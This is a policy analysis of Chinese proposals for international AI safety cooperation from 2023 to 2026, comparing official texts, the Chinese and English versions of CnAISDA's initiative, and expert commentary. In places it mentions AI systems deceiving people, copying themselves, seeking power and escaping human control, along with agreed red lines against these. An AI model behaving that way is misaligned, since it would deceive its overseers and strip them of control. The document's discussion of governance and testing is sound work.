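# Chinese Proposals for International Cooperation on AI Safety Research

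## Who in China writes proposals for AI safety cooperation?

Since 2023, Chinese ministries, universities and laboratories have published proposals for international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. In one of the more practical ones, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed that Chinese and US agencies designate emergency contact points for AI. Officials on one side would then know whom to reach on the other if an advanced model behaved unexpectedly or an AI failure hit critical infrastructure. The proposal addresses the concern that a government with little time and little trust could mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate. Xiao also suggested that the two governments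 identify categories of infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both regard as unacceptable.

Here, a proposal means a published text by a Chinese body that names things countries should do together on AI safety. Xiao's article qualifies, although it binds no one. The safety pledges that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made in December 2024 do not, because they concern the companies' own conduct. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe those pledges as a domestic version of the ones developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024.

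Five authors of such proposals differ in how close they stand to the state and in whom they write for.

| Author | Type of body | Relation to the state | Main audience | Form of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, through the Foreign Ministry and the World AI Conference (WAIC) | Central government | Is the state | All governments, developing countries above all; the United Nations | Initiatives and action plans |
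| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of research institutions | Claims government support; exact tie unclear | AI safety institutes abroad | Joint initiative, workshops |
| CISS, Tsinghua University | University think tank | Advises decision-makers | US officials and experts | Articles, talks between experts |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research laboratory | State-backed | AI researchers and developers | Safety tests and technical papers |
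| Concordia AI | Social enterprise in Beijing | Independent | Policy experts in China and abroad | Reports, speeches, talks between experts |

The government presents its proposals mainly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which takes place every July in Shanghai. In 2024, China gathered ministers from more than thirty countries there for a roundtable, so AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* understates the conference's earlier international role when it describes it as almost exclusively domestic until 2025. Xi Jinping himself spoke at the conference in July 2026 and called for measures to "forestall loss of control", meaning a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by MIRI, a US research group that campaigns on extreme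 AI risks. Other ministries now write proposals too. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports on a plan that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued with other departments at the same conference.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) says it was founded in November 2018 and offers policy suggestions for decision-making. Its head, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, which may help explain why Xiao's suggestions read like an agenda for diplomats.

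Shanghai AI Laboratory has closer ties to industry and to its home city. Acting mayor Gong Zheng unveiled it at WAIC in July 2020, as He Wei (2020) reported in *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*. The German think tank MERICS counts it among China's "New R&D Institutes" in its *Profile* of the laboratory. Its primary aim is to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the US policy institute IAPS. IAPS nevertheless ranked it among the most promising Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes, because its researchers had built tests of, for example, whether a model will help a user make biological or chemical weapons.

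Concordia AI is the only one of the five with neither state nor university backing. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore conference. Its staff handle relations with the UN and the international AI summits, take part in expert talks and publish research on AI safety in China, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile of one of its managers. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Tse argued for international red lines for safety testing, in remarks that Concordia AI later published. The organisation also writes detailed English-language surveys of Chinese AI policy, which are a source on other groups' proposals.

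The five overlap a good deal. Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory both belong to CnAISDA, and Fu Ying of CISS introduced CnAISDA to foreign audiences in Paris. Xiao is also a deputy head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which helped organise the Paris event. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed workshop at WAIC on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, co-hosted by CISS, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). When two of the five propose the same thing, they may be drawing on the same small group of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a wide Chinese consensus than it first appears.

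### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese writers can use it without specifying which they mean. English-speaking specialists often use "safety" for accidents and for systems that escape their operators' control, and "security" for attacks and theft.

The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". For example, the clause 鼓励各国加大对人工智能安全技术的研发投入, from the initiative that CnAISDA presented in Paris, could equally be translated as encouraging countries to invest more in research on "AI safety technology", which suggests methods for keeping a system from going wrong, or on "AI security technology", which suggests protection against hackers. CnAISDA's own English version uses "safety" here but translates the same phrase as "AI security" two points later. Similarly, the English text of Xiao's article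 refers to "AI safety and security", while the Chinese version, Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, has the single phrase 人工智能安全.

The word also covers content that the Chinese authorities define as harmful. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out an *anquan* assessment, and Singer and colleagues note that these assessments focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive output. A foreign institute that agreed to exchange *anquan* tests with a Chinese partner would need to ask which tests were meant, since they could concern biological weapons, data leaks or censorship.

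*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, points out that balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi's core messages. Chinese institutions therefore tend to name the two together. CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development first and its English name puts safety first, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the order reflects what each audience wants to hear. They may be reading too much into it, since an English report on the Paris event from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), also puts development first.

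Official translators have at times switched between "security" and "safety", so a change of word in an English text is poor evidence of a change in policy. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks for "equal emphasis on development and security". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the official English text of a major Communist Party decision in July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure the "safety" of AI, where translators of some earlier documents had used "security". The same decision grouped AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, a much broader set of concerns than "safety" suggests in English.

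### Frontier AI, safety institutes and two kinds of dialogue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model stops being a frontier model once developers release enough stronger ones. Much of the international discussion of catastrophic risk concerns frontier models because their makers cannot fully predict what they will be able to do.

An AI safety institute is a national body, usually backed by government, that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. IAPS sorts their work into technical research (including tests of individual models), standards, and international cooperation. Singer and colleagues counted ten jurisdictions with such a body by February 2025, though several of the newer ones paid little attention to catastrophic risk. The British institute has since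 replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

China had no AI safety institute in November 2024, when the ten founding members of an international network of such institutes met in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina could not establish why. Chinese ministries may have moved slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. The lack of a Chinese counterpart made formal membership harder, and CnAISDA filled that role three months later.

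Chinese and foreign experts speak for their governments when they meet in an official dialogue. Xi and President Biden announced one on AI in November 2023, and the delegations met in May 2024. Concordia AI credits that process with a November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. There was no second round for more than two years. Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and Xiao wrote with those talks in mind.

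Track II dialogues are talks between experts who do not represent their governments. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, held fourteen rounds on AI and international security between October 2019 and August 2026. They also produced parallel glossaries of AI terms, which are useful because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". In another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western computer scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross: copying itself without permission, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deception.

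Track II participants can be this specific because their proposals bind nobody, which is also the weakness of the format. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand frontier risks best work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the power to make policy or manage a crisis. An idea from a Track II meeting therefore has to reach governments before it changes anything.

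### The texts of 2023 and 2024

Official Chinese proposals build on one another and often reuse earlier wording. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai traces their development in the university's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025), from the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, through a UN resolution and a capacity-building plan in 2024, to an action plan in 2025. Jiang does not mention the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at a British-hosted summit in November 2023. The declaration belongs in this history because its language on extreme risk is far more specific than that of the Initiative or the two 2024 texts.

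Xi announced the Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within days, China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded it to the Secretary-General (China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). On safety, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for a risk-based system for testing and assessing AI, with management by tier and category. The ministry said developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, keep it under human control at all times, and build it so that others can review, monitor and trace it. It also said countries should work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups, and it supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

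This was of little use to a tester, because the ministry did not say who should run the tests or which dangerous capabilities to look for. The scientists in Beijing named such capabilities five months later. The ministry was more direct about access to technology. It said all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and it opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, presumably with US export controls in mind.

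The Bletchley summit opened two weeks after Xi's announcement. Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and said that Beijing was ready to do more to help build an international governance framework, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that frontier AI poses particular risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that these could come from deliberate misuse or from unintended problems of control. They also accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier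 AI safety.

That promise is China's best textual basis for claiming a place in joint safety research, and it is in tension with the network of institutes that met a year later without China. But the Declaration does not oblige any signatory to admit another. Each country was to build its own policies and collaborate "as appropriate". The signatories also welcomed help for developing countries to strengthen their AI capacity, so they already agreed on that theme before China made it the subject of a UN resolution.

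In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. China then proposed its own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. Capacity-building means helping countries with less AI to use and govern it, through infrastructure, training, data, tools and advice. The resolution does not cover military uses.

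In this resolution, safety is more a condition than a programme of work. The preamble says that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and lists evaluation and testing among the stages of a system's life. Concordia AI counts safeguards against malicious use among the resolution's aims, but the adopted text mentions malicious use only in the preamble, as a risk. The operative paragraphs, where the UN General Assembly tells states what to do, deal with money, connectivity, skills and the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms. The Assembly encouraged international research cooperation and voluntary joint laboratories, but did not ask that any of them work on safety.

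In September 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) to carry out the resolution. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented it at a UN meeting in a speech titled *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). The plan has five goals and ten actions for China to take. The first four goals concern infrastructure, industrial use, skills and data. The fifth concerns safety, on which the ministry went further than in 2023. It supported risk-assessment frameworks and standards under the UN that work across borders and consider developing countries' interests, and it proposed that countries jointly assess the risks of AI research and applications.

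The last of the ten actions is an offer to share policies and technical practice in the testing, evaluation, certification and regulation of AI, above all with other developing countries. The offer has no date, budget or responsible agency. The only countable promise, elsewhere in the plan, is to hold ten training workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Ten months later, the government returned to risk assessment and shared testing in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which devotes one of its thirteen points to safety.

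## What does China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan propose on safety?

WAIC published the Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day Premier Li Qiang opened the event. The plan uses the phrase "we hereby put forward" without identifying "we". China Daily (2025) described it as a joint initiative of China and global partners, but the text lists no signatories. In a letter dated 30 July, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the plan to the General Assembly (Fu, 2025). He called the plan a follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024.

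The plan has a preamble and thirteen articles, most of them on building and using AI.

| Article | Subject | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seizing the opportunities of AI | None |
| 2 | Innovation | None |
| 3 | Use of AI across industries | None |
| 4 | Digital infrastructure | None |
| 5 | Open-source ecosystem | Technical safety guidelines for open-source communities |
| 6 | Supply of good data | Privacy and data security |
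| 7 | Energy and environment | None |
| 8 | Standards and norms | Technical standards, including ones for safety |
| 9 | Use of AI by the public sector | Regular safety assessment of those systems |
| 10 | AI safety governance | The whole article |
| 11 | Global Digital Compact | A UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue |
| 12 | Capacity-building | Platforms for mutual recognition of safety tests |
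| 13 | Participation beyond governments | Safety cooperation between companies; contact between researchers and regulators |

Article 10, which covers safety, is about 160 words long in English, roughly a tenth of the plan. Seven other articles have a clause or two on safety, and five have nothing on it.

### Article 10, clause by clause

The sentences of Article 10 have no grammatical subject in the Chinese text, which is normal in official Chinese, and the translators added "we need to" each time. Neither version makes clear whether countries should take these steps together or separately. Only the last sentence explicitly mentions international cooperation, and a government could carry out much of the article alone.

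**Risk assessment.** The plan calls on countries to assess AI risks promptly and propose measures against them, with the goal of a widely accepted safety governance framework. The Chinese word for assessment here, 研判, means studying a situation and forming a judgement. The article covers testing separately, later on. Experts from two countries could, for example, write a joint annual report on models that find flaws in software, and their governments could then agree on what each would do. The report would be a form of information exchange, which would become regulation once the governments acted on it. The drafters did not name any risks to start with. China does have a domestic AI Safety Governance Framework, and *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao et al., 2026), describes its second version as covering risk classification and technical measures.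 Chinese officials would probably offer the domestic framework as a first draft of the international one.

Under **tiered management**, a regulator sorts AI systems by type and level of risk and puts stricter duties on the higher levels. For this to work across borders, two countries would have to agree on which level a medical chatbot, for example, belongs to, or at least publish a table that converts one country's levels into the other's. The Action Plan proposes only to "explore" the idea, although the Foreign Ministry had already called for tiers and categories in 2023.

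The plan uses firmer language on testing, saying that countries should "build" a system for testing AI risks. To share such a system, two countries would have to choose a dangerous capability, write a test for it, agree on which results are too dangerous, and get access to the models. Writing the test is a research task, but the threshold and the access depend on regulators and companies. The plan does not specify who should do the testing or whether it should happen before a model is released.

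The plan's Chinese text refers to 威胁信息共享和应急处置机制, or mechanisms for sharing threat information and handling emergencies. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says countries should promote "the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response". In cybersecurity, threat information means the technical traces of an attack, which companies and agencies share so that others can block it. A mechanism is a standing arrangement. An occasional exchange of information would satisfy the English text, but to follow the Chinese text, two countries would each need to name an office, agree on which incidents to report and how quickly, and decide who may read the reports.

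The UN's Spanish version follows the looser English. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on the conference, errs the other way by listing a "global framework" for sharing threat information, though the Chinese clause contains neither "global" nor "framework". Either wording describes information exchange, and the closest parallel is the emergency contact points that Xiao Qian of CISS proposed a year later. Rivals would find such exchange hard to do well, since a useful warning may reveal a weakness in the sender's own systems or how the sender found a weakness in the recipient's.

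The plan calls on countries to improve their rules on data security and personal information, including during the collection of training data. This is mostly domestic regulation, so two countries could each tighten their own laws and would need to cooperate only where data cross the border. Many English-speaking readers would consider this a privacy issue, but it fits the Chinese term *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

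**Traceability.** The Action Plan proposes that countries explore ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. A regulator who finds a harmful output could then identify the service that produced it and perhaps the user who requested it. This is also a form of regulation rather than research. Two countries would need their providers to keep compatible records, and each would have to answer the other's requests for them.

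The plan proposes open platforms for exchanging information about best practice. This is the easiest of its safety proposals to carry out, since a shared website and an annual workshop would probably be enough.

The plan's one sentence on research calls for more investment in technological research and development, secure development practices, and AI that is more interpretable, transparent and safe. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the output it does. Transparency usually means that developers disclose how they built and tested a model. The plan has no programme or money for joint work on these topics, such as shared research funding or laboratories comparing methods. Concordia AI takes the sentence to mean more research funding for interpretability, transparency and safety, which is probably what the drafters intended. But in both the Chinese and English versions, the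 funding and the three qualities are separate items in a list, so a government that spent more on AI research of any kind could claim to have done its part.

By this count, Article 10 has three items on regulation, three on information exchange, one on research, and a testing system that needs both research and regulation. Interpretability is the only established research field in it. The drafters left out deception by AI systems, loss of control, and help with biological or chemical weapons. They also dropped the 2023 demand that AI stay under human control at all times. The nearest phrase in the plan is "safety and controllability", one of six principles in the preamble.

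They almost certainly knew about these topics. Li Qiang said at the conference's opening that humans should always control AI, according to Concordia AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo that April, warned at the main forum that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. In the days before the conference, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also in Shanghai, had signed a statement that future systems might deceive people and escape control.

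The omission may be because the plan addresses every government, and few of them have companies that build frontier models. Another possible reason comes from *From innovation to deployment*, in which Wu (2025), of Fudan, reads the plan as an argument for governing AI less as a laboratory innovation and more as infrastructure already in use. That would explain why the drafters wrote more about services, data and records than about unsolved research problems.

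### Safety in Articles 9, 11 and 13

Article 9 covers governments' own use of AI and mainly aims to promote deployment. Public bodies should give priority to reliable AI in health care, education and transport, and regularly assess the safety of those systems. The plan gives no more specific schedule than "regularly" for any safety check. Two health ministries could exchange reports on the errors of a diagnostic system they both use, which would be useful and not very sensitive. But testing whether a hospital system misreads scans would reveal little about whether a frontier model would help someone make a weapon.

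Article 13 calls for AI companies from different countries to talk to each other and cooperate on ethics and safety "in specific domains and scenarios". It also calls for think tanks and international forums to create platforms where researchers, developers and regulators stay in touch. Track II organisers can cite this official Chinese text when they invite people. Such meetings were already taking place. On the sidelines of the same conference, Concordia AI, CISS, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and three other institutes held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Experts there discussed how to organise an emergency response, which the plan only calls for.

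Article 11 calls the United Nations the "main channel" and supports the early launch of two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Chinese text omits "independent" from the panel's name. This may be simple abbreviation, and it is too little evidence to infer a policy, but independence is a large part of such a panel's value to countries that distrust each other's experts.

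Both bodies now exist. The panel has forty experts, according to Yao et al., and presented preliminary findings at the first session of the Global Dialogue. All 193 UN member states took part in that session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and a second will follow in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This is the clearest case of a proposal in the plan being carried out, but China deserves only part of the credit, because UN members had committed to both bodies in the Global Digital Compact a year before the plan. The panel's task is to assess evidence, which is closer to research than anything else in Articles 9, 11 and 13. The Dialogue had a broader agenda, with recurring themes that included AI divides, capacity, human rights and the protection of children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance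 Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

### What Xi Jinping and the conference chair added in 2026

Xi attended the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 and gave the keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In the second of its four observations, on safety, he called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably with foreign technology restrictions in mind.

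The Action Plan already included emergency response, but not monitoring and early warning, which require someone to watch test results or incident reports and raise the alarm before harm occurs. Xi also restored the 2023 language on human control.

Near the end of his speech, Xi called for forestalling loss of control. In the official English version, governments should "constantly" refine their measures for this because AI is advancing so fast. The Chinese wording in the bilingual text is somewhat stronger: the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve the measures.

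The specialists who discussed the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) disagreed about the significance of this. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS identified it as Xi's first known AI-specific reference to loss of control. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. She also noted his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as the consequences of their use. Even so, she was not convinced that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had defined human control much more broadly, to include preserving human judgement.

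Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a small but real shift, because Chinese leaders used to mention safety only briefly, near the end. She thought the shift came about because Chinese models are now approaching the frontier and a government that wants to lead has to engage with risks that worry other countries. She left open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected tighter rules within China, probably with more testing of models' capabilities before release. If she is right, China would be building part of the testing system in Article 10 on its own, and would at least have something to compare with other countries.

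Arcesati's caution seems justified. We can't tell from one phrase in a speech what Chinese laboratories will have to do, and every promise in the speech that included a number was about something else, such as 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for thirty of them.

The chair's statement from the same conference is more specific about frontier models. It came out on the day of the speech, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). In the full text, published by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), four of the fifteen points (7 to 10) are mainly about safety and security, a larger share than in the Action Plan.

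Point 7 largely repeats Xi's list and adds tiered management. In point 8, the chair warned that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The chair also told leading AI companies to do research and development "with prudence", put guardrails on large language models and deploy frontier models safely. The Action Plan does not address the companies that build these models as directly.

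In Point 9, the chair proposed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, should have clearly defined authority to make decisions, limits on their behaviour, and mechanisms for tracing what they do and raising alerts. The chair also wanted better "endogenous security capacity", which presumably means safety built into the agent. Point 9 extends traceability from the services in Article 10 to the actions of individual agents. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, reported in the DigiChina forum that discussion of agents and robots at the conference included whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to the end of use.

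Point 10 includes crisis management and emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale". The English text now includes both the word "mechanisms" and the global reach, which makes it stronger than the English text of Article 10. But the rest of the point is about terrorists, extremists and organised crime, so a government could argue that the mechanisms cover only attacks and not an accident with a frontier model. That would be a serious gap for the contact points Xiao has in mind, where the first question is whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

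A chair's statement is also a weak instrument, because the host issues it and governments do not accept its contents merely by attending. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, Yao (2026) argues more favourably that the guardrails, limits on agents and risk alerts mark a move from principles to concrete objects. That is a fair description of the wording, but the statement still has no test, reporting deadline or named office.

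### Who would carry the plan out?

Concordia AI read the Action Plan as strongly supporting joint testing and emergency protocols, but doubted its practical effect because it was issued under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and no government body had publicly taken on the work. The plan also has no budget or timetable. China's 2024 capacity-building plan, by contrast, included a training target that outsiders could check.

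Fu Cong's letter partly answers the complaint that the Action Plan was issued in the conference's name, since an ambassador does not send a document to the General Assembly without his government's support. But the letter does not assign the work to anyone. Xi's list of China's contributions to global AI governance since 2023 included the UN resolution, the 2024 plan, an initiative on applying AI and the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but not the Action Plan. Perhaps he left it out only because the conference is its formal author, but the omission is still odd, given that China had circulated the plan to every UN member.

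Some Chinese commentators reply that the work has begun. Within weeks of the plan's release, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang 2025), a column for the state news agency Xinhua, presented the thirteen actions under the heading "From consensus to implementation". A year later, Yao et al. argued that global governance had moved on from principles to mechanisms, capacity-building and projects. Their summary of China's work around the plan lists cooperation with multilateral bodies, open-source models, capacity-building, digital infrastructure and industrial applications. The list omits joint safety tests and the exchange of threat information, so the reply is better evidence of work on the development articles than on Article 10. These commentators are also not disinterested. Yao Xu, who led the team and also wrote the favourable reading of the chair's statement, is secretary-general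 of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which opened at the July 2025 ceremony where the plan was released.

WAICO might eventually take on some of this work, though its stated purpose is chiefly to narrow the AI divide. The Bletchley Declaration has no budget or deadline either, but the British and American governments announced institutes to test models in the same month as the Declaration. China's nearest counterpart, CnAISDA, was five months old when the Action Plan appeared, and the drafters gave it no task.

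## What does the China AI Safety and Development Association propose?

At its launch in Paris in February 2025, five months before the Action Plan, CnAISDA presented the Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development, which Singer and colleagues reprinted in English and Chinese. In its six points, CnAISDA names catastrophic and existential risks and asks scientists and governments to agree on red lines, neither of which appears in the Action Plan.

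| Point | Subject | Research named | Institutions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global safety governance | None | The United Nations; AI safety institutes |
| 2 | Misuse | None | None |
| 3 | Catastrophic risks | Safety technology; scientific consensus on risks and red lines | None |
| 4 | Information sharing | Exchange of information on research and development | Standards organisations; multilateral platforms |
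| 5 | Technical safeguards | Scientific plans; exchange of research and tools | An international research network; expert panels on risk |
| 6 | Capacity-building | None | Platforms for capacity-building and for safety testing |

CnAISDA mentions research in points 3, 4 and 5, but proposes a new organisation to do it only in point 5. Throughout the text, it calls on governments and urges the leading AI countries to act, but assigns no work to its own members.

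### What the six points would require

Under point 1, the United Nations would host consultations on governance, while AI safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. CnAISDA then adds its most ambitious goal, that the international community should keep abreast of the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. Somebody would have to learn what companies are building, judge whether a model is dangerous and have the power to stop it, but CnAISDA does not say who. Many of China's leading developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Stopping such a model after its release would be close to impossible, because other people would already have copies.

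At the launch event, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, questioned the UN's role. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, he said that extreme risks such as loss of control depend more on coordination among the major countries with the most advanced technology, and that a global network of safety research institutes would be key. He is probably right about loss of control, since only a few governments have authority over the companies that build frontier models, and they could agree on tests without waiting for everyone else. The argument for involving the UN is that a catastrophe would also hit countries with no such companies, which would have no say in a deal among the few. CnAISDA's proposal includes both the UN and the institutes rather than choosing between them.

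Point 2 covers disinformation and the illegal use of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational crime groups, the same three groups the Chinese government named in 2023. Cass-Beggs considered deepfakes and misinformation mainly a matter for each country's own rules. If so, countries can do little together on disinformation beyond comparing their laws.

In point 3, on catastrophic risks, CnAISDA asks for consensus on red lines without proposing any. Its leaders could have drawn on the five red lines that scientists had agreed on a year earlier in Beijing, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, is one of the main conveners of those dialogues. Perhaps the eight institutions could not agree on such a specific list, or perhaps they wanted governments to help write it. Point 3 also encourages countries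 to invest more in safety technology, without specifying an amount.

Under point 4, CnAISDA wants countries to share information about safety standards, regulation and research. Point 4 does not mention accidents or attacks, so this exchange would be much less sensitive than the sharing of threat information in the Action Plan. A foreign institute could start by sending its published test methods.

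Point 5 of the Initiative comes closest to a research programme. Laboratories in several countries could, for example, divide up the work of detecting deception in AI models, run each other's tests and report to a common panel. Some exchange of tools already happens without any agreement between governments. AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. CnAISDA does not say what the network should study first or who would pay for it.

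Under point 6, the leading AI countries would help others through infrastructure, cooperation platforms, testing platforms and policy exchanges. A shared testing platform could let a country without its own specialists check a foreign model before using it in hospitals, but infrastructure is much less closely tied to safety.

### Differences between the English and Chinese versions

The most important difference is in point 3. In English, CnAISDA wants scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, it asks only for early warning of such systems (进行预警). A threshold is a level fixed in advance, such as a score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, above which a developer would have to add safeguards or stop. Countries would need to agree on the test and the level, whereas a warning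 only requires someone to see a danger and tell the others.

AI Frontiers went further than either version by writing that the document "establishes" these thresholds. CnAISDA only proposed setting them, and only in English.

Point 3 has two smaller differences. The Chinese version calls for *further* scientific consensus on risks and red lines, which implies that some already exists. It also calls for the *application* of AI technology to be safe (技术应用安全), where the English refers to "AI technologies". This might lead a reader of the Chinese to think more of products in use and less of models in the laboratory.

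In point 2, the English version opposes "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", while the Chinese opposes making and spreading false information (虚假信息). Disinformation usually means falsehoods spread on purpose, but the Chinese phrase does not require intent. The Chinese version also leaves out the manipulation of opinion. Both versions defer to each country's laws, so a government with broad rules against false information could cite this point to defend them.

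The Chinese version of point 5 is stronger. It includes a call for governments to cooperate more (加强合作), which the translators left out, so under the English version each government could improve AI safety on its own. In the Chinese version, the experts would also handle testing and evaluation (测试评估), where the English has only "assessment", which they could do by reading reports. 科学计划, translated as "scientific plans", can also mean a joint scientific programme. The Chinese version also provides for the supply (供给) of technical tools, which the English changes to their exchange. A country with no tools of its own could benefit from a supply but would have little to exchange.

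Point 6 is also more closely tied to safety in the Chinese version, where the goal is to improve developing countries' capacity for AI *safety* governance and countries would build the testing platforms together (共建). The English version uses "AI governance capabilities" and doesn't mention building the platforms together. It also uses "AI-developing nations" instead of "developing countries", which could include a rich country with a small AI industry.

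Hurried translation could account for all of the differences between CnAISDA's Chinese and English versions. A wish to show foreigners a tougher text could explain only the difference on thresholds, because the English is weaker than the Chinese on testing and joint work (points 5 and 6). The differences do not reveal which version came first or which would prevail in a dispute. A foreign institute should not count on Chinese support for thresholds until a Chinese partner confirms it, but it has good reason to ask about joint testing platforms, because CnAISDA has already endorsed those in Chinese.

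### Fu Ying and the launch

Fu Ying, the head of Tsinghua CISS, spoke at a Tony Blair Institute forum in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day before CnAISDA's own event. CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) summarizes what she said. Asked why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it had set up a network with government support and that this was equivalent to other countries' institutes. She said that many Chinese agencies, institutions and companies work on AI safety, and that a network lets all of them take part and share what they know.

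Singer and colleagues offer a more political explanation. In late 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's institute, and creating a network meant the government did not have to choose one. The two explanations are compatible, since letting everyone take part also avoids choosing. However, DigiChina noted that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a similarly named group in Shanghai were missing from the list of members.

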